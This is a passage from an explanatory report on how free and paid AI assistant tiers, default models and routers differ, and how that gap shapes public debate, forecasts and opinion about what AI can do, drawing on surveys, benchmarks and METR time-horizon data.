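Some workers don't know whether their employer provides a chatbot. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* describes an earlier survey in which about 18% of people who had used AI in the past week said their job provided one, and another 18% weren't sure.

Epoch AI asked who pays for AI at work again in July and October 2026, but the three waves aren't directly comparable. The March question went only to people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The July question went to 469 workers who had used AI at least partly for work. That group included people who use it for an occasional email, who are presumably more often on free plans. In October, Epoch AI replaced separate questions about each service with one overall question. A change in the employer-paid share between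 waves could therefore come from changes in the questionnaire.

### Checking the survey against OpenAI's counts

OpenAI's counts suggest that paying users are a small minority worldwide. In February 2026, according to DoNews, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so about 6.6% of users had a paid account. By December, more than 100 million of its 1.2 billion users had one, or about 8.3%. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the number of subscribers has not necessarily doubled, because the earlier figure of 50 million excluded business accounts. With those 9 million included, the increase is about 70%.

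The share is much higher in the American survey, where 31% of adults had used ChatGPT that week and 7% had paid access to it. If everyone with paid access used it that week, about 23% of users were on a paid plan. Americans can afford subscriptions more easily than most people elsewhere, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the 4% who said they pay for ChatGPT themselves would be about 11 million people. That is about a fifth of OpenAI's individual subscribers worldwide, which is plausible. The 3% with an account from an employer or school would be about 8 million, almost as many as the 9 million business users OpenAI counted worldwide. OpenAI may not have included school accounts in that total, and some respondents were probably wrong about their plan, so the 4% is the more reliable figure. It equals about one in eight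 of the Americans who used ChatGPT that week.

### The GPT-5 router

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to select it from a menu, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Only 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users then used a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) quotes.

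GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, was a group of models. Some were fast and cheap to run, while others reasoned before answering. A router sent requests to a reasoning model when they seemed to need more thought. Within days, the share using a reasoning model rose to 7% among free users and 24% among Plus subscribers.

Suppose 1,000 people use ChatGPT on the same day, and 50 of them have Plus. At most 13 would use a reasoning model at the old rates, compared with about 79 at the new rates. Most of the additional people would be on the free plan.

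Altman gave these figures three days after the release, when many people were presumably trying out GPT-5 with hard questions, so some of the rise may have been temporary. The figures also include people whose requests the router sent to a reasoning model without their asking. Many of them may not have known they had used one.

Some users did notice that their old models were gone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author missed the warmth of GPT-4o, the previous default. Other people complained that the router gave them weaker models than they were used to. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so the upvotes amounted to about one for every 70,000 users, though many others may have disliked the change without going to Reddit.

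OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the router and promised to show which model was answering. It also restored GPT-4o for subscribers, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router for Free and Go users. From then on, GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, answered their questions unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

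Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* reproduces OpenAI's release note, which gives the reason for the change as "To maximise choice". This is hard to accept as the full explanation, because the change mainly removed an automatic upgrade, though it did benefit people who wanted a quick answer every time.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports two other explanations for the rollback, both given to WIRED. OpenAI said feedback showed that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The two explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may not come back the next day.

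The third reported reason, cost, is the press's interpretation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money, and The Decoder also points to the expense of sending more requests to reasoning models. This is plausible, because the share of free users who got a reasoning model had risen at least sevenfold, and free users brought in no subscription income. OpenAI kept the router for paying customers, but that doesn't show whether cost was the reason, because those customers cover more of the cost of reasoning and had also been more willing to choose it.

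The router also sent messages that showed signs of distress to models better suited to handling them. OpenAI said free users no longer needed this rerouting because GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

OpenAI has apparently not published how many free users chose a reasoning model after December. If the share of free users getting one each day fell back below 1%, more than six in seven of those who had been getting one daily no longer did.

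### What answers people now

The default model for free users has improved several times since then. It changed to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 and to GPT-6 Luna in October. The table shows which models ChatGPT used in early December, according to OpenAI's release notes.

| How someone uses ChatGPT | Model |
|---|---|
| Typed chat on Free or Go | GPT-6 Luna |
| Typed chat on Plus or Pro | GPT-6 Sol |
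| Typed chat with the "Pro" reasoning option | GPT-6 Astra |
| ChatGPT Work or Codex on Plus or Pro | A choice that includes GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Talking aloud | GPT-Live |

Even subscribers may not get the model they have read about. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, it made them available only in Work and Codex. Plus subscribers using the ordinary chat box still got GPT-6 Sol.

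Free users don't always get much worse answers than subscribers. In August, OpenAI tested models on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, gave 62% fewer responses with at least one factual error than the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid model, gave 68% fewer. Free users therefore got about nine tenths of the improvement.

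OpenAI ran that test itself, and it covered only one kind of question and none of the GPT-6 models. Counting responses with at least one error also favours short answers, which contain fewer statements that could be wrong. The gap between free and paid models may be much wider on long or difficult tasks.

Free users who press the Think button for more reasoning see a window that also offers an upgrade to Plus. Subscribers can use a slider to set how much thought goes into each answer. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking, so the long waits that reportedly put people off the router should be less of a problem.

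### Voice mode

In April 2026, the version of the assistant that people could talk to aloud was among the weakest, though many people would expect it to be the most advanced. Willison (2026) reported that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended, which suggested a model from the time of GPT-4o. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT two months earlier (OpenAI, 2026).

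A model can be wrong about its own cutoff date, so this answer alone would be weak evidence. But Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, also thought the company had somewhat neglected voice mode. He pointed out that it was failing on very simple questions, in videos people shared on Instagram, while Codex could spend an hour reorganising a large program.

A person could easily have used both versions on the same day, typing a question at lunch and getting a good answer, then asking something similar aloud in the car and getting a poor one. Unless they knew that different models had answered, they might have blamed their wording or concluded that ChatGPT was unreliable.

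GPT-Live, the voice model OpenAI introduced in July 2026, largely solved this problem. Voice use has almost doubled since then. The total number of weekly users grew by only about a fifth between August and December, so most of the increase in voice use must have another cause. The better model is the most likely cause, though OpenAI also added features such as new voices and connections to other apps.

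OpenAI will retire its older voice modes on December 11, but people who show ChatGPT live video or share their screen will still get the older Advanced Voice system. Showing an assistant a broken boiler through a phone camera probably seems even more futuristic than talking to it, but it still relies on the system that Karpathy criticised in April.

### Whether people notice

In the March survey, Ipsos asked people who had used AI in the past week how often they ran into limits. The first column combines everyone who said at least once or twice a month.

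| What happened | At least monthly | Never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant prompted them to upgrade to a paid plan | 39% | 48% | 12% |
| They had to wait before sending more messages | 34% | 52% | 13% |
| They met some other limit | 26% | 53% | 20% |
| The assistant switched them to a less capable or slower version | 18% | 57% | 25% |

People were about twice as likely to be unsure about a switch to a weaker model as about a wait or a request to upgrade. A person who has to wait can see that they can't send another message, but a weaker model may only give a slightly worse answer.

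The 57% who said "never" may well have been right. Since December 2025, free ChatGPT users had started with the fast model, so they could use a weaker version all month without the assistant switching them to it. The question doesn't measure how many people knew a stronger version existed. It would be better to ask people which model answered their last question and compare their answers with their account records.

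ChatGPT's free plan now has unlimited text conversation, so fewer of its users should have to wait, and they have one less reminder that a paid version exists. The survey also covered other companies' assistants, so the change affects only some of the people in the table.

### Why defaults matter more than announcements

OpenAI had released and publicised reasoning models before GPT-5, including o3 and o4-mini, but fewer than one in 100 free users used one on a given day. GPT-5's router raised that to seven in 100 without requiring users to learn what a reasoning model was. The share more than tripled among Plus subscribers, who were paying partly for better models.

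GPT-5 also received far more publicity than most releases, so some of the increase may have come from people who read about it and chose to try reasoning. But a change in the default can reach people who have read nothing about it. After the October update, every free user who asked a question got an answer from GPT-6 Luna.

A new default can also make the product worse for people who were happy with the old one, as the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o showed. It affects only people who open the assistant, so announcements and shared pictures are still better at bringing in new users, as the Ghibli-style portraits did in 2025.

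### Whether everyday questions need a stronger model

Most people may lose little by using the default model. They mostly use assistants briefly, and a reasoning model is unlikely to improve a birthday message enough to justify a long wait. According to Platformer, some people probably already use reasoning models when a simpler one would do.

An example that OpenAI chose to promote GPT-5.6 Sol supports this view. Someone asks whether they can cycle across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. The older and newer models both answer that the rider will probably stay dry and should bring a light layer for the wind. The newer answer is much shorter, which is an improvement, but the rider would have made the same decision either way.

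The router's results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Even while it was running, 93% of free users did not use a reasoning model on a given day. OpenAI designed the router and had to pay for the extra reasoning, so it may have set the router to send only the hardest questions to reasoning models.

A stronger model also helps ordinary users less than its test scores suggest. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o lost most of its lead over a much smaller model when people asked the questions in their own words.

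The argument is weaker when more is at stake. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit, and the answer depends on three dates and an exception in the lease. A fast model may overlook the exception and still write a clear, confident reply. The tenant would have no obvious reason to press Think, since participants in Steyvers's experiment could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

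Questions that need more thought may be a small share of all messages, but many people eventually ask one. In Pew's February survey, a fifth of American adults said they use chatbots for medical information. To press the button for more thought, a free user must first recognise that a health question needs it, which can be hard without already knowing the answer.

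## How the gap shapes public debate about what AI can do

A free user, a subscriber and a programmer who runs several agents at once can argue about "AI" without noticing that they are describing different products. This confusion explains much of the disagreement over what AI can do, but much less of the disagreement over whether AI is good for people. Some people in the technology industry nevertheless think it explains the public's doubts.

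### Shumer's warning to friends outside technology

Matt Shumer's essay *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) put the argument to friends and family who don't work in technology, and it spread widely online that February. Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, which sells AI writing software, described how AI had taken over the technical part of the job. Shumer could explain an app in plain English, leave for four hours, and come back to finished software that the AI had already tested and corrected.

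Shumer argued that people who doubted such accounts were judging AI by what they had tried in 2023 or 2024, or by a free version "over a year behind" the paid one. Even subscribers could get a poor impression, because the apps often start with a faster, weaker model. Shumer advised paying $20 a month, selecting the strongest model and spending an hour a day giving it real work.

In February 2026, free ChatGPT users got GPT-5.2 Instant, which was two months old and belonged to the same series as the model Shumer recommended. By release date, then, the free version was not "over a year behind". But GPT-5.2 Instant answered without long reasoning, so on hard problems it may have done no better than the best paid models of a year earlier. The bigger difference between free and paid plans is now in agents, which OpenAI offers mainly to subscribers.

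Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed with the essay that AI can finish long, complex tasks at record speed, but called its tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, used the essay to argue that nobody in the industry knows how to talk to ordinary people.

In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* described the AI divide as partly one of knowledge. It said heavy users of the newest models experience a revolution, while the average person gets a smarter search bar and a faster inbox. Axios compared the divide to electricity in 1930, when nearly 90% of American urban homes had power but only about 10% of farms did.

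The comparison works for the most expensive plans, but not for assistants in general. A farm family in 1930 might have wanted electricity and been unable to get it, whereas anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT for free. Most people who don't use chatbots say it's because they aren't interested. Axios partly concedes this, noting that most people don't know what to do with AI even where it is free.

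### Why the same year of progress looks different

Paying for a better model may not change someone's mind about what AI can do if they use it only for tasks where it has improved little. Programmers who work with agents often point out that the largest recent gains have come in programming, mathematics and research. Someone who pays $200 a month but asks only for recipes and polite emails could reasonably conclude that little has changed.

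Training is part of the reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can check the result, as it can by running tests on a program. No such test exists for a good wedding speech. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, gives the same explanation for the strong gains in coding and mathematics. Money probably matters too, since businesses pay well for software, which gives AI companies a strong reason to concentrate on it.

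Dana, the nurse with the free account, might say that her emails to the landlord read much as they did a year ago, while her brother might say that his "dot" now runs errands no assistant could have managed then. Both would be telling the truth, and either would be wrong about AI only if they assumed that the other's experience must be the same.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026), an enthusiast, recommends Anthropic's newest top model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but says it won't be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses". Opus 5.5 is itself a very strong model, so the comparison doesn't show that free users miss nothing.

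Opinions could also split among people who use the same model. Suppose a carpenter hears that ChatGPT is brilliant and asks it harder and harder questions about joinery until it gets one wrong, then decides it is a toy. An accountant who uses it every day has learned which requests work, and she tolerates occasional mistakes because it saves her hours. He now has less reason to use it again and she has more, so their opinions drift further apart.

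Some of this fits existing research. Vafa and colleagues found that an assistant's mistakes changed people's expectations more often than its successes did, and most of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT less for a task after it had misled them. But nobody seems to have measured whether the public's beliefs about AI's abilities fall into two clusters. To test this, a survey would have to ask people which assistants and models they have used, what they used them for, and which specific tasks they think the best AI can do.

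### Tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours

People who think the public is behind can point to strong results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

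A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can hand over 27 hours of work and expect to get it back finished. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. In such a curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a simple value chosen for illustration, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would do as follows:

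| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 99% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 33% |

An enthusiast will quote the 27-hour figure. Someone who can't check the work needs it to be right nearly every time, so they should care more about the 16-minute figure. The two could disagree strongly about what AI can do while accepting every number in the table.

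The 27-hour figure is also less certain than the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method. But a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The horizons could also be too low, since accounting for tasks that human testers failed would raise them by 28% to 47%.

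Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly reposting METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. But the chart mostly covers software tasks, and models did worse on METR's own tests of judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

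### Forecasters also expected too little

If free users underestimate AI because they see only weaker models, people with better information should underestimate it less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

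| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
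| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem by about 2054 | The median AI researcher, in December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

The survey in the last row included more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and they are very unlikely to have based their views on an old free chatbot. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

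Even people with every advantage missed this, which suggests that access is only part of the explanation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* offers another explanation, which is that people differ in how far they will extend a trend. Two people can therefore look at the same model and disagree about how much AI will improve in the next year. Todd's mistakes fit this account. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether this would last and often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one.

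Todd also misread small gains in test scores. The odds of a right answer roughly double when a score rises from 2% to 4%, as they do when it rises from 10% to 20%, even though the first gain looks trivial next to the second. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of points each year will underestimate the gains when a model passes through the middle of the scale.

Some forecasters, however, predicted recent AI progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. These respondents probably followed AI more closely than most people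 do, but their success shows that the progress was foreseeable.

Cautious forecasts about AI's effects on the wider world have sometimes been right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Todd may have been too optimistic only about revenue. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a much-praised set of predictions, and notes that the technical ones held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Someone who was right about AI and mathematics deserves attention on the next mathematics result, but that record is weaker evidence about what will happen to dental receptionists' jobs.

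### When the strongest models still fall short

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the verdict on whether AI could do the organisation's jobs as "not yet". According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

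One newer model beat that score in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

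Epoch's staff had the newest models and knew how to use them, so Shumer's comparison with a flip phone can't explain their disappointment. The results also count against Shumer's February prediction that if AI can "kind of" do something now, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly within six months. An Epoch researcher who tried to automate his own work that month found that AI failed every task. Nine months later, on a wider set of tasks, models still fell short, though the best got most of the way to completing them.

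Epoch's standard is demanding, however. A report that isn't good enough for a research organisation might still be very welcome to a parish council with no researcher. The test also involved only one employer and few tasks. It shows that a well-informed person can have good reasons to be disappointed, but not that a disappointed free user would feel the same about a stronger model.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why test scores overstate how useful AI models are. Designers often build tests to distinguish new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular test.

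The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and on 15.8% once the index included Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best rate today is probably higher.

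Both sides can quote that result accurately, because the success rate rose more than sixfold but a randomly chosen project would still have failed about five times in six. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another but can't establish how much better. A small increase in score may mean a huge increase in usefulness or hardly any.

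*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) allows for both experiences. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, though it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its weaknesses are no longer just simple errors or hallucinations, so they have become harder to describe to someone who hasn't run into them.

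### People can believe in AI and still dislike it

Shumer feared that people who underrate AI won't prepare for it, but Americans worry more about its effect on jobs than experts do. In surveys the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of the public were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of experts who work in AI. The surveys predate all the models in this section, so both figures may have changed.

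Most people don't dismiss AI as hype. Yam reported that 21% of the public thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it really is, 36% thought the descriptions were about right, and 36% thought people were making too little of it. People can expect AI to change a great deal without knowing what an agent is.

Americans are generally wary of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 63% of American adults think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think too slowly. Over the next 20 years, 40% expect its effect on society to be negative, 16% expect it to be positive, and 31% expect equal amounts of both. People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, which 31% expect to be negative and 23% expect to be positive.

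Axios cites two of these figures as evidence that trust has fallen as use has grown, but a single survey can't show a fall. Pew does have an earlier figure for confidence in regulation, and the change is small. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67%.

That change was small because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. The share of Republicans who lacked confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Members of both parties use chatbots at almost the same rate, so experience with assistants can't easily explain the difference. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely explanation.

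People can also distrust AI's future while being satisfied with it today. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so around six in ten users find that chatbots help their productivity. A translator, for example, may be pleased with how fast she works with ChatGPT and also afraid that her clients will soon manage without her.

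### Whether more use or knowledge would change opinion

If using AI made people like it, groups that use it more should be more positive. Pew's results on what people expect AI to do for them personally don't follow that pattern:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 20% | 37% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 26% | 30% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 24% | 28% |
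| Aged 65 or over | 23% | 17% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 34% | 24% |
| Men | 50% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 17% | 33% |

What people stand to gain or lose from AI may shape their views of it more than how much they use it. Adults under 30 are slightly more likely to use chatbots than other age groups, and they are the most negative about AI. Adults in upper-income families use chatbots at the same rate but lean positive. Men and women also disagree about AI, though they use chatbots about equally. A 24-year-old looking for a first office job will spend most of a career in the next 20 years, while a well-paid manager may expect to benefit.

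Among adults who have heard a lot about AI, 29% expect it to have a positive effect on them, compared with 17% of those who have heard a little. The share expecting a negative effect is 31% in both groups. The higher positive share among those who have heard a lot is offset by a lower share who aren't sure, 12% compared with 24%.

Information may help undecided people make up their minds without reassuring those who are already worried. The figures could also mean that many people changed their views in opposite directions and the changes cancelled out. Hearing a lot about AI may not be the cause at all, because men are more likely than women to say they have heard a lot (55% compared with 41%), and men are more positive about AI anyway. People who like AI may also read more about it.

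Experts' optimism about AI is imperfect evidence of what it can do. In Pew's surveys, 51% of experts were willing to trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. Experts know more about how AI works, but people who expect good things from AI are also more likely to choose a career in it, and they benefit financially from a boom in AI.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could recruit several thousand people on free plans and give a random half of them three months with a strong agent, plus some help applying it to their work. Both halves would answer questions before and after the three months about what AI can do and, separately, about whether they welcome it. The researchers would have to avoid praising the agent, because Morabito and colleagues found that a flattering description raises people's opinion of a model.

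Such an experiment might well make people think more highly of AI's abilities and also worry more. Shumer, an extreme case, uses the best models all day, thinks they are astonishing and tells readers to build up their savings. A successful demonstration might therefore frighten the people a company hopes to win over.

### How to write about what AI can do

A headline such as "AI can now do 27 hours of work" would mislead nearly everyone who read it, although it is close to a real result. A careful journalist could write that the strongest public models complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and that most of these tasks are in software. Readers could then see that about half of attempts fail and that the free app on their phone may not do as well.

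It also helps to report how recent a model is and who judged its work. A story about a voice assistant failing a simple question may be true without showing what agents can do, just as a story about a mathematical proof is poor evidence that a free assistant will read a lease correctly. For claims about jobs, tests such as Epoch's and the freelance index are more useful than exam scores, because people graded the work as they would grade a colleague's.

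AI companies know which plan, country and setting each feature requires, and could state these in the first line of an announcement. They could also publish results for the default model alongside those for the strongest. Companies like the idea that the public is behind, and the forecasts support it. But when someone doesn't use a feature, the company may not have made anything that person needs, which was Evans's objection to talk of an overhang.

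AI experts can also be badly wrong about how other people use AI. Nearly 80% of the experts in Pew's survey thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. The experts may have been closer to the truth if they were counting AI that people use without noticing. Even so, as Wiblin observes, people who think about AI all day can lose touch with how everyone else feels about it.

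Lawmakers need different evidence for different decisions. To write rules on dangerous abilities, they need to know what the strongest models can do, including those that companies have restricted to a few organisations, because one capable user is enough to cause harm. A legislator can't judge that risk by trying the free version of ChatGPT. Lawmakers writing rules on medical or financial answers mostly need evidence about the default model and how people phrase their questions.

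Axios reports that the US Labor Department published a national framework for AI literacy in February 2026, and that several AI companies helped raise $500 million in June for a retraining initiative. Training may help people who want to use an assistant but don't know how. It does little to address the concerns of the 31% of adults who expect AI to affect them badly, because many of them may understand the technology well enough and still doubt that they will share in the benefits.
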